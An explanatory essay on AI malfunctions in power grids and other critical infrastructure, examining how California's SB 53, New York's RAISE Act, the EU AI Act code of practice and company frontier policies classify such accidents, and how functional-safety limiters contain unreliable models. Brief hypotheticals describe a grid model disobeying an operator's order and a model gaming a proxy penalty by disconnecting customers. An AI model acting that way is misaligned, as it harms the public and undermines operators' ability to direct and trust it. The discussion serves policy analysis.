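# AI malfunction in critical infrastructure without an attacker or loss of control

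## What counts as an ordinary AI malfunction in critical infrastructure

Artificial intelligence systems forecast demand, advise staff and in some places operate equipment on power grids, transport networks and industrial plant. They can malfunction without an attack or a loss of human control. Laws and company policies on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, though each law adds its own thresholds) list the catastrophic risks that developers should assess. These lists mostly cover weapons, cyberattack and loss of human control, and it is much less clear where an ordinary accident belongs.

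In a hypothetical case, a regional grid company uses a model to balance supply and demand. On a cold evening, demand rises by 200 megawatts in a few minutes. The rise is harmless because reserve power stations are already meeting it, but the model misclassifies it as the start of instability and disconnects 200 megawatts of customers, or 200,000 homes at one kilowatt each. Engineers call this load shedding, and they do it deliberately when they would otherwise lose the whole grid. *Assured autonomy* (2025), a paper on combining generative AI with the mathematics of planning, lists it as the extreme fallback, to be used after cautious changes to generation and automatic protection.

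The case is invented, but it is nearly the same as an example from the consultancy Gartner, in which a predictive model mistakes demand for instability and cuts off whole regions. Gartner's *Misconfigured AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country* (2026) predicted that the event in its title would happen by 2028. Gartner sells advice on the subject and the announcement gives no method, so the forecast shows little more than that people in the industry worry about the scenario.

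### Three causes of the same blackout

Suppose instead that an intruder had broken into the company's network and fed the model false voltage readings. The model would have worked as its builders intended, but with false data. This is an attack, and the remedy is better security. It still does not fit neatly into the cyber category of a frontier risk list, because that category covers AI that carries out or assists attacks on computer systems, and here the AI was the target. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024), a report on a workshop of American officials, operators and researchers, makes a similar distinction between malicious use of AI against infrastructure and the vulnerabilities and failures of AI that operators run themselves. A corrupted data feed belongs in the second group, along with plain error.

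Or suppose the readings were true, but an operator had ordered the model to leave customers connected and it disconnected them anyway. That points towards loss of control, a state in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. But one disobeyed order does not amount to loss of control if an engineer then switches the model off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of general-purpose AI, defines the term more strictly. It applies the term only to systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and it treats today's unintended behaviour as a reliability problem.

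In the last version, the model does the job its operators gave it, using accurate readings, and gets the answer wrong. This is an ordinary malfunction, meaning harm from an AI system that errs while doing its assigned task, with no attacker and no loss of control by its operators. A likely reason is brittleness, meaning good performance in familiar conditions and sharp failure outside them. The model may have been trained on winters when demand rose gradually, before thousands of households installed heat pumps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes this as "out-of-distribution failure" and gives the example of a system that misclassifies images when the background lighting changes. An engineer's wrong setting could also cause the error, and the result would still count as an ordinary malfunction.

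The three evenings look the same from the street, and at first they may look the same in the control room too. The American and Australian cyber-security agencies, joined by agencies from five other countries, warn that when staff cannot follow how a model reached a decision, they struggle to diagnose the error and take longer to recover (CISA and ASD's ACSC, 2025, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*). This is a problem for any scheme that sorts accidents by cause, because the company has to reconnect its customers before it knows the cause.

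Internal and external causes also overlap in some cases. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) separate weaknesses inside an AI system, such as failed sensors, worn hardware and software defects, from external problems, and add a mixed class in which outside pressure exploits an internal weakness. In their view, the most consequential vulnerabilities come from designs that fail to anticipate surprise, rather than from outright malfunction. Such a system may do nothing when it should act, or act when it should not. The definition above covers both, since a system that handles a surprise badly has still erred at its task.

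Ordinary malfunctions are harder to distinguish from misalignment. Suppose the company had trained its model by penalising every episode of instability, and the resulting model disconnected customers at the slightest sign of trouble because that kept the penalty low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says models can become misaligned when they are trained on a poor proxy for the intended goal, and it discusses misalignment under loss of control. But the operators could still switch this model off, so it counts as an ordinary malfunction under the definition used here, though there is a reasonable case for calling it misalignment.

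### The systems in question

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure endangers life or the economy, such as power, water, transport, communications and payments. Governments define it differently. The European Union's 2022 directive on critical entities names eleven sectors, including food, space and public administration (listed in Sharma and Pursiainen). The United States counts sixteen, and both lists include energy.

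The most important part of a power station or waterworks here is its operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and move physical equipment. An error in this technology can open a valve, whereas one in office software may produce a wrong invoice. The American standards institute NIST defines operational technology to include building management and fire control as well as industrial control systems, and CISA and ASD's ACSC adopt that definition.

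Little of the AI in operational technology seems to be frontier models. CISA and ASD's ACSC place predictive machine learning in the layers from field sensors up to site-wide supervision, and large language models typically in the business networks above. They say language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in operational technology. In 2024, Crichton and colleagues reviewed US agency reports and other studies on finance, energy and water, and found no explicit example of generative AI in operational technology and fairly limited use of older kinds of AI.

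Researchers have since begun to close the gap. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) reviews several language-model agents for power grids. One of them, Grid-Agent, looks for breaches of voltage and thermal limits and tests reversible fixes in an isolated environment before accepting any. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) presents a first step towards agents that run simulation studies for the operator of a high-voltage network. So far these look more like research and planning tools than controllers of live equipment. Today the balancing model in the invented case would most likely be a purpose-built predictor, and a law that covers only frontier models would not apply to it. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants frontier risk lists to address grid accidents.

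### Advice, approval and closed-loop control

How much harm an error does depends heavily on what the system may do without human approval. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three features of a deployment that affect how severe a loss of control could be: how critical the surrounding system is, what resources and channels the AI can reach, and which actions it has permission to take. The same features matter for an ordinary mistake. Operators can most easily change the permissions, which come in roughly three levels.

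At the lowest level, the system advises and a person acts. One example is GridOptions, a tool in a control room at TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) describes how GridOptions looks up to 24 hours ahead for congestion, when parts of the grid would carry too much power, and proposes ways to relieve it. Operators make every decision and carry out every action. The tool presents several options with evidence for and against each, because a single recommendation to accept or reject encourages people to rely on it too much or to ignore it.

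All eight operators who use GridOptions took part in the evaluation. They completed its tasks well, some of them with help, and their trust in the tool averaged 69 out of 100. But Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that the test never presented a poor proposal, so it doesn't show whether the operators would catch one. If the hypothetical balancing model only gave advice, its call to disconnect 200,000 homes would appear on a screen. An operator who checked the frequency would see nothing wrong and leave the homes connected, and the error would take only a minute of their attention. But an operator who was used to trusting the model might disconnect the homes without checking.

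At the next level the system prepares an action and carries it out once a person approves. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend this for high-consequence decisions such as restoring service after an outage. *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (2026) similarly recommends that agents used in research pause for human approval at critical judgements and never make grid-operating decisions independently.

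An early version of a tool at Swissgrid, the Swiss transmission company, is a real example that nearly fits. According to Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, a company blog post of February 2026, the tool recommended which control energy to activate, meaning the power that Swissgrid calls on at short notice when generation and consumption don't match. The recommendations had no effect until staff acted on them, but the fit is inexact because the post does not specify whether staff pressed a button or placed the order by hand. The control room hardly used the tool, partly because using it took so much time, and Swissgrid brought in a team of interns to raise the usage rate. Approval takes labour, which gives a company that wants the benefit of a tool a reason to remove that labour.

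Requiring an operator's approval is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In the hypothetical case, the model would report an emergency and request permission to disconnect, and the operator might have only seconds to answer. If the emergency were real, refusing could lose the grid. If it were not, a single hurried approval would be enough to cause a blackout.

At the highest level of automation, closed-loop control, the system acts on its own readings without a person approving each action. Swissgrid moved its tool to this level between January and May 2025. According to Steiner, the AI now determines which control energy the grid requires, picks the most economical offers and activates them automatically, while operators keep an overview and regularly check the results. Sharma and Pursiainen call this "human-on-the-loop" because the supervisor can interrupt the system, but it does not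 wait for approval. They accept automation without routine supervision for jobs where people are too slow, such as balancing load within milliseconds, provided the design guarantees safety.

If the hypothetical model runs in closed loop, the homes lose power before anyone notices. The model then goes on reading the grid it has just altered. Reserve stations are feeding in 200 megawatts for customers who are no longer connected, so supply exceeds demand and the frequency rises. The false alarm has now caused a real disturbance, which the model may also misread. CISA and ASD's ACSC urge caution with AI that directly influences control because problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. They advise infrastructure owners to limit such control where no human is in the loop.

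Closed-loop authority is worrying when a wrong action hurts people and nobody can quickly reverse it. High authority alone does not make a system dangerous. Swissgrid's tool activates balancing power but, as Steiner describes it, has no role in disconnecting customers, so a small error would probably show up first as a larger bill.

### AI faults, software faults and electricity demand

News coverage tends to run together three different troubles, and only AI that malfunctions is at issue here.

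Ordinary software malfunctions too. If the balancing model were replaced with a hand-written rule that disconnects customers when demand rises faster than a set rate, a misplaced decimal point in that rate would cut power to the same homes. Someone could read the rule and correct the number, whereas a trained model has no single line that an investigator could identify as the fault. Gartner's announcement doesn't clearly separate the two kinds of failure. Its analyst Wam Voster warns of "a flawed update script, or a misplaced decimal", and either could bring down a controller with no AI in it. CISA and ASD's ACSC use a definition of AI broad enough to include some rule-based automation, though their guidance concentrates on machine learning and language models. The narrower sense is more useful here, so AI means a system that has learned its behaviour from data. Ordinary software failures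 are still a good comparison because they show what happens when many operators depend on the same faulty product.

Grid problems caused by data centres' electricity demand do not count as AI malfunctions. Data centres that train and run AI models draw a lot of power, and their load can change quickly enough to cause problems for a grid. The models may be working correctly when this happens, and a steelworks with the same demand would cause the same problems.

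The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents that includes an entry titled *AI Data Centers Cause Power Grid Instability and Blackout Risks*. The entry groups twelve news articles from August and September 2025. The monitor classes seven of them as reports of an AI hazard, four as background and one, about sudden swings in load, as an actual AI incident. According to the entry's overall explanation, which is labelled "AI generated", there is no indication that any AI system had malfunctioned or been misused. A count of AI accidents on power grids based on such records would wrongly include this one. A year earlier, participants in a workshop reported by Crichton and colleagues had raised the underlying problem that operators lacked clarity on what counts as an AI incident and which incidents they should report.

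People disagree about who should be responsible for ordinary AI malfunctions in critical infrastructure, and whether lists of frontier AI risks should include them. One view is that responsibility belongs with each sector's regulators and operators, who know the equipment and already work to keep it safe. Another is that the cyber and loss-of-control categories cover these malfunctions well enough. A third is that they need their own category, because an accident with no attacker and no loss of control can fall outside both.

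## How frontier AI laws and company policies classify infrastructure harm

Lists of frontier AI risks mostly classify harm by its cause, so a blackout that kills 60 people may or may not count as a catastrophic risk, depending on why the power went out. The definition of catastrophic risk in California's frontier model law does not cover plain error, and New York has copied that definition. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act mentions major accidents and disruption of critical sectors, but the code of practice that fills in the details gives both less weight than weapons or cyberattacks. Company policies are designed to detect dangerous abilities in a model, which makes them poorly suited to identifying models that make mistakes.

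### California's failed bill and its successor

California's legislature passed its first frontier AI bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have required developers to take reasonable care against four kinds of "critical harm". The first was mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. The second was mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The third was harm on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would have been a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The fourth was any other grave harm to public safety and security of comparable severity.

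This definition mentioned infrastructure as the target of an attack, but its negligence wording and catch-all left some room for accidents. A human engineer whose gross carelessness kills people can face a manslaughter charge, and a lawyer could have argued that a model causing a blackout through gross carelessness was the same kind of conduct. It is hard to guess whether a court would have agreed, because courts have little experience judging whether software was careless.

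SB 1047 also addressed infrastructure outside the context of attacks. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down promptly and to consider, before doing so, whether the shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The drafters apparently expected some infrastructure to depend on these models, but they wrote no rule specifically for mistakes a model makes while it is running.

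The law firm Goodwin, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of the law that California went on to adopt. That law is *California SB 53* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

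- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or, if a human did it, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

These changes removed most of the ways SB 1047 could have covered accidents. The definition no longer mentions critical infrastructure, even as a target. It also drops the catch-all and gross negligence, and the remaining crimes are not ones that people commit by honest mistake. Legislators did widen the law by loosening the casualty threshold, which an earlier version of SB 53 had set at more than 100 deaths, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

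In the findings that precede SB 53's binding text, the legislature expresses concern about catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions" and gives hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. Loss of control is the only malfunction among the three, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk has no clause for any other kind of malfunction.

### Sixty deaths under SB 53

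Suppose the grid company from the earlier example asks a frontier model for advice on the same cold evening. The model makes the same mistake, but this time it only recommends disconnecting a district. The operator agrees, and 60 people who rely on electric heating or medical equipment die before the power returns.

The case probably meets the opening conditions of the definition. More than 50 people died in one incident. SB 53 treats a general-purpose model as a frontier model if its training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold this model is assumed to exceed in the example. Making the model available to the grid company counts as deploying it. The law requires only that the model materially contributed to the deaths, so the case can qualify even if the developer blames the operator who accepted the advice. The law excludes harm caused in combination with other software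 only if the model did not materially contribute to it.

It is less certain whether the risk would count as foreseeable. A developer that marketed the model to control rooms would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable, but one that sold a general assistant might succeed.

The case then fails on the model's conduct:

- **Weapons assistance.** The model gave advice about electricity supply, and nobody built or released a weapon.
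- **Unsupervised cyberattack or crime.** This clause has two requirements, and the case has to meet both. The model must have acted with no meaningful human oversight, but here an operator read the advice and carried it out. If the operator approved it in two seconds without looking at the frequency, a lawyer could argue that the oversight was not meaningful. The conduct must also be a cyberattack or the equivalent of murder, assault, extortion or theft. Murder in California requires malice, which can include conscious disregard for human life but does not include an honest misreading of a grid.
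- **Evading control.** The model answered the question its user put to it. The operator could have ignored the answer or switched the model off.

The 60 deaths therefore fall outside the definition, and SB 53 does not require the developer to assess that kind of risk beforehand. The developer probably has no duty to report the deaths afterwards. The law requires a report within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident", which means harm from a catastrophic risk, tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to injury, certain kinds of deception by the model, or a loss of control that causes death or injury. The loss-of-control item has no minimum number of victims, and the law does not define the phrase, so someone might argue that it applies here. That argument would be weak because the operator could have overruled the model at any moment.

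The result would be the same if the model ran in closed loop and disconnected the district itself. The lack of human oversight would be easy to show, but the mistake still wouldn't amount to murder or assault. SB 1047 might have covered this version through gross negligence or the catch-all, but the bill didn't define "mass casualties", so someone would have had to decide whether 60 deaths qualified.

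A blackout that killed nobody could easily cost more than $1 billion, but SB 53's $1 billion threshold covers only damage to property or loss of property, and a factory's lost day of production may be neither.

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to revise the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It doesn't have to review the definition of "catastrophic risk", which contains the list of conduct, so adding accidents to that list would probably take a new decision by the legislature.

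### New York's copy

New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI law, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in 2025 and rewrote it the following year. The law firm Cooley explains in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) that the rewrite replaced the original definition of harm with California's definition of "catastrophic risk". The amended text follows SB 53 almost word for word, and the 60 deaths would fall outside it for the same reasons. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

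New York's RAISE Act differs from California's law in the provisions around the definition. Its findings repeat California's sentence about catastrophic risks almost exactly but omit the words "malicious uses and malfunctions". Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, rather than the 15 days California allows. From 2028, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services must publish an annual report that includes any updates to the act it recommends. The act doesn't limit which definitions those updates can address, so officials could use the report to propose adding infrastructure accidents. The act also leaves duties under other laws in place, so a utility would still answer to its usual regulators.

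### Major accidents in the European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act comes much closer to describing the blackout. *Recital 110* includes "major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors" among the systemic risks that general-purpose models could pose, and adds that a model's reliability influences those risks. It also mentions the capacity to control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure, and the possibility that one event sets off a chain reaction affecting an entire city. A plain error in a control room easily fits this language. However, the Act's duties are in its articles, and a recital only explains the law and guides its interpretation.

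A code of practice sets out how developers of the most capable models can meet those duties. The EU's AI Office published the first draft on 14 November 2024, as the think tank CSIS reports in *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The draft listed critical infrastructure among the areas where models might have "large-scale negative effects", according to *European AI Office Publishes First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary on the legal news site Mondaq.

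By the third draft, in March 2025, the drafters required developers to assess cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and had put other types of risk on an optional list for them to consider. *EU AI Act* (2025), a comment on the draft from Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, called loss of control closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard. It suggested moving every mandatory risk except cyber offence to the optional list.

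The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), published in July 2025, kept the same four risks and called them "specified systemic risks". Developers that sign the Code must identify and analyse all four for every model it covers. Critical infrastructure appears among these risks as a target of cyberattacks. The entry on loss of control does not describe a model that makes errors but that people can still direct, modify or shut down.

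Of the four entries, only the CBRN one mentions accidents, covering "attacks or accidents". A toxic release caused by a model helping to run a chemical works could arguably qualify, although the rest of the entry is mostly about weapons, dangerous materials and malicious actors. That argument would not extend to a model that blacked out a city.

Major accidents and harm to critical infrastructure survive in another part of the Code, as examples that developers must draw on when they look for further risks. The procedure has three steps:

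1. The developer compiles a list of risks that its model could pose to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.
2. It analyses their nature and sources. The sources named in the Code include "lack of performance reliability", access to critical infrastructure, and use of a model for jobs that do not match its capabilities.
3. It decides which of the risks are systemic.

An ordinary malfunction could easily pass the first two steps, but the third is harder. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on the model. If an older, weaker model would have made the same mistake about the grid, the developer can argue that the risk isn't specific to advanced models. If only one grid company uses the model, the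 developer can argue that the error won't spread. The answer might change if thirty grid companies relied on the same model, or if they would have trusted only a very capable one.

Unlike California, the EU does not exclude plain error, but it largely lets developers decide whether to include it, provided they explain their reasoning to the AI Office. The reporting rules are firmer on infrastructure. Developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption, according to the law firm BCLP in *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

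### Company policies and the international report

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a policy listing the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. The companies revise these policies often. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tracked biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and for automating AI research, and kept cyber operations under review. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 covered CBRN, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and reasoning that might help a model undermine human control.

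None of the three had a category for a model that makes a mistake while doing an assigned job. They covered infrastructure mainly as a target of cyberattacks. OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, for example, described a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

The 60 deaths would also have fallen below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, which was thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A much larger blackout might still not have met another of OpenAI's criteria, that the harm be new, because ordinary software can already cause a regional blackout.

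OpenAI's October 2025 usage policy forbids customers from automating high-stakes decisions about critical infrastructure without human review. This puts the responsibility on customers such as grid companies, and OpenAI's own safety testing doesn't have to cover the risk.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which has no legal force, has the clearest category for a plain error, because it counts reliability problems as malfunctions, along with loss of control. The findings in SB 53 also pair malicious use with malfunction, but they don't mention reliability problems.

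| Text | Where infrastructure comes in | Would a plain error count? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | As a target of cyberattacks, and as something a shutdown could disrupt | Possibly, through gross negligence or the catch-all |
| SB 53 | Absent from the definition of catastrophic risk | No |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Absent from the definition of catastrophic risk | No |
| Recital 110 | Disruption of critical sectors, and control of physical systems | Yes, but a recital imposes no duty |
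| EU Code of Practice | As a target of cyberattacks, and as an example of further risks to consider | Only if the developer judges the risk to be systemic |
| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | Through cyberattacks on critical systems | No |
| Anthropic's policy (May 2025) | No category of its own | No |
| Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025) | No category of its own | No |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | As a factor in how severe a loss of control could be | Yes, as a reliability problem |

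### How accidents dropped off the lists

AI safety researchers used to write often about accidents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) is entirely about them, and defines them as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poorly designed AI systems. One of the five problems it covers is how a system behaves when conditions no longer resemble its training data. It gives the example of an agent that overloads a power grid because it wrongly but confidently perceives a shortage in one region. The malfunction in the hypothetical blackout is almost the same, except that the grid company's model supplies too little power instead of too much.

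In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that the two usual categories of AI risk, accidents and misuse, were too narrow. Both draw attention to the last step before the harm, when a person misuses a system or a system misbehaves. Zwetsloot and Dafoe kept accidents as one of the main categories but proposed adding structural risk, which concerns how a technology changes people's situations and incentives. In the blackout case, structural risk would include any pressures that led the grid company to rely on the model.

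By 2023 a different way of classifying the risks had taken hold. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, by Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, proposed testing models for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattack or manipulation, and for a tendency to use those capabilities harmfully. Its rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it was misused or misaligned. The paper still covered unintended harm, but mainly harm caused by a capable model with the wrong aims. Dafoe was a co-author, so the group knew the older vocabulary.

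This approach is practical for a developer, who can start from a disaster, identify the abilities a model would need to cause it, test for those abilities, and prepare safeguards for any model that has them. But it is of little use for ordinary malfunctions. The grid company's model causes harm because it can't distinguish a harmless peak in demand from an emergency, and a test for dangerous abilities would probably show nothing unusual. Capability does matter indirectly, because people hand more authority to systems that usually perform well, but a developer could see this only by studying how customers use the model.

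Legislative documents indicate that lawmakers took up this approach. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early version of SB 1047 used the term "hazardous capability" for a model's capacity to make certain harms significantly easier to cause. In SB 53, legislators merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk", according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The bill's findings state that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently. The legislature required large developers to publish such frameworks but let them set the thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

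In Europe, the link is partly through Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the 2023 paper with Shevlane and later helped lead the drafting of the EU Code. No document shows that either of them moved accidents out of the main list, and it would be unfair to assume so. One reason given in the Code for the choice is that it took account of international approaches. That explains the treatment of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control well enough. It doesn't fully explain the treatment of infrastructure, because Recital 110 includes interference with critical infrastructure in its summary of what those approaches had identified.

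The legal definition of systemic risk is a better-documented explanation. It requires the risk to be linked to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and Samwald and colleagues repeat that requirement in the Code. Under such a rule, a risk that comes from poor performance is less likely to be listed, whoever drafts the list.

Other explanations are inferences. A model's weapons and hacking skills may be easier to measure than its reliability in a control room run by someone else. Companies also had some influence on the wording of SB 1047, which moved forward with amendments from Anthropic (TechRepublic, *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*). Hardly anyone may have raised the subject of infrastructure malfunctions. Eight of California's members of Congress complained that SB 1047 concentrated on large-scale disasters and neglected more demonstrable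 risks. Their letter gave misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes, environmental impacts and lost jobs as examples, but did not include infrastructure failures.

Another possible reason is that the drafters thought other laws were better suited to the job. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), quotes the third draft's explanation that the optional risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". CDT was objecting to the treatment of fundamental rights, and thought the other laws left gaps. The same reasoning would fit a grid accident better, since power companies had safety rules and regulators long before frontier AI existed, but it is only an inference that the drafters had grid accidents in mind.

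## The view that infrastructure regulators and operators should handle these accidents

Power companies had regulators and safety engineers long before frontier AI laws existed, and one view is that they should keep handling ordinary AI malfunctions. The best-known statement of the outlook behind this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They treat AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, which people can control through familiar institutions. For accidents, they argue that "deployers and developers should have the primary responsibility", and that safety regulation should fill the gaps that market forces leave. According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, they oppose AI safety laws they see as overly aggressive, such as California's vetoed SB 1047,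 but their argument doesn't extend to laws on the harms of today's AI.

### The operator decides what the model can reach

The balancing model from the blackout case can wrongly order 200,000 homes disconnected without harming anyone while it runs on an engineer's laptop with last winter's data. The same mistake causes a blackout if someone connects the model to the circuit breakers. The developer could test the model for months without learning which will happen. The grid company knows because it made the connection, and it also chose what takes over when the model fails. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about misuse, that whether a capability is harmful depends on context the model often lacks. Their argument seems to fit accidents at least as well.

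They also point out that heavy regulation already applies to most high-risk sectors, whether or not a company uses AI. A regulator that holds a utility responsible for supplying power doesn't first have to establish whether a model, a relay or a tired engineer caused a blackout. Someone classifying the same blackout in a list that sorts harm by cause would have to know this.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect careless use of AI to be bad for business. In their example, the self-driving car company Cruise lost its licence and fell behind Waymo, which was more cautious. This argument is less convincing for a power grid, because a household can't switch to another transmission network after a blackout. Most of the pressure to be careful therefore has to come from the regulator.

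People who hold this view doubt that requiring a person to approve every action would work. In most settings, they think, the person ends up approving actions without properly checking them, or the company loses out to a less safe competitor. They prefer methods from older engineering fields, such as fail-safes, circuit breakers that halt operations at a set threshold, and "least privilege", which means giving a system access only to what its task needs. These methods, which infrastructure engineers have used for decades, are the best reason to take this view seriously.

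### How a simple limiter contains an unreliable model

Functional safety is the engineering discipline of showing that a control system will reach a safe state when part of it fails. Its general international standard is IEC 61508. The blackout case can illustrate the method, with invented numbers.

The engineers begin with a hazard analysis, in which they list the harmful things the system could do and trace them back to their causes. For the balancing model, the hazards include disconnecting customers while the grid is healthy and leaving them connected while the grid collapses. At this stage it hardly matters that the component is a trained model, because a broken relay could create either hazard.

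Next they decide how rare each hazard must be. In *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (2025), David Dalrymple, who runs a research programme on provably safe AI at the British government's research agency ARIA, writes that nuclear power standards often require the chance of a dangerous failure to be below 1 in 10,000 per year. Suppose the grid company adopts that figure for wrongful disconnections, and its trials show that the model orders one about once a year. Another safeguard then has to stop all but one in 10,000 of those orders. IEC 61508 sorts safety functions that rarely have to act into four integrity levels, according to how often they fail when needed. One failure in 10,000 is at the strict end of level 3, which runs from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000.

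The company could meet that target with an independent protective layer, in this case a small limiter between the model and the circuit breakers. The limiter measures the grid's frequency with its own sensor and lets the model disconnect customers only if the frequency has dropped below 49 hertz, on a grid that normally runs at 50. On the cold evening, the grid is healthy and the frequency is close to 50, so the limiter blocks the model's order to disconnect customers, and an alarm alerts the staff to the conflict.

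Engineers can trust the limiter because it uses no data on demand, weather or heat pumps. They can test its one rule exhaustively and estimate how often its sensor or switch will fail. It must also be independent of the model. If both read frequency from the same data feed, one bad reading could cause both to err, and if the model could change the 49-hertz setting, the limiter could no longer reliably constrain it.

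Finally, the engineers define the safe state, which for the first hazard is keeping customers connected. That would be dangerous in the second hazard, a collapsing grid, so the company keeps its conventional relays, which automatically disconnect customers at low frequency. These relays don't use AI, so they still protect the grid if the model fails completely.

Engineers have contained complicated software in this way before, according to *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing based on research by Tim Roxey, a former chief security officer of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Some engineers put the limit for mathematically proving software correct at about 20,000 lines of code, and modern industrial controllers exceed it. For certain systems where failure would have extremely severe consequences, designers therefore wrapped the controller in a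 simple logic device that they could test fully. The device kept the controller within bounds without removing its useful features.

However, the limiter does not make a very bad model acceptable. If the model ordered a wrongful disconnection every day instead of every year, the same limiter would let one through about every 27 years.

A limiter that reads only frequency can also block the right action. Operators sometimes need to disconnect a district because a power line is about to overload, even though the frequency is normal, and the limiter would block the disconnection. Engineers could add a rule about overloaded lines, then one about voltage, but each exception makes the limiter harder to test. Dalrymple describes the same problem with a rule that stops an AI from shutting down a power station when demand is high. The rule prevents one mistake, but it could also prevent a shutdown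 that is needed because the station's equipment has failed.

A limiter on the breakers offers less protection against bad advice. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* describes an invented incident in which an operator raises the limit on a vehicle-charging station because a machine-learning forecast wrongly indicates spare capacity. The chargers overload the local supply line, which disconnects. The equipment may well survive, but the area loses power. The briefing proposes automatically comparing such decisions with live readings from the grid, which would add another layer of protection earlier in the process.

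### What safety standards make of learned components

The limiter works because it has no learned components. It is harder to determine whether a trained model could itself perform the safety function, and the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 gives little help. Its tables of software techniques mention AI as a way of correcting faults and recommend against it at every integrity level except the lowest.

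Testing alone can't establish that dangerous failures are rare enough. To show with 95% confidence that a system has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing dangerously in a year, the company would need about 30,000 years of operation without such a failure. Simulation can produce those years quickly, but they count as evidence only if the simulator includes the conditions that would make the model fail. Dalrymple gives the example of a transformer that overheats in an unexpected heatwave just as cloud cuts solar output. Testers might have tried each event separately but never both together.

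Standards bodies have more recently tried to accommodate learned components. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first class, and engineers can identify additional methods that would make the second acceptable. For the third, nobody can yet identify methods that would be enough. Sharma and Pursiainen note that the report also covers non-AI safety functions, like the limiter, for equipment that an AI controls. They also cite ISO/IEC TS 8200, which covers whether people can observe an AI system, take over from it and verify that they can do so. They conclude that more autonomy is acceptable only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take control in time.

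The briefing *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* proposes a cruder rule. Its contributors included staff from the equipment makers ABB, Honeywell, Rockwell Automation and Schneider Electric, though it is not an official position of the International Society of Automation, which hosted the work. The briefing draws a "bright line" against autonomous generative AI in the most critical control systems, where a person must make the final decision. It allows other machine learning to act alone even in those systems, on the grounds that such models can be deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output.

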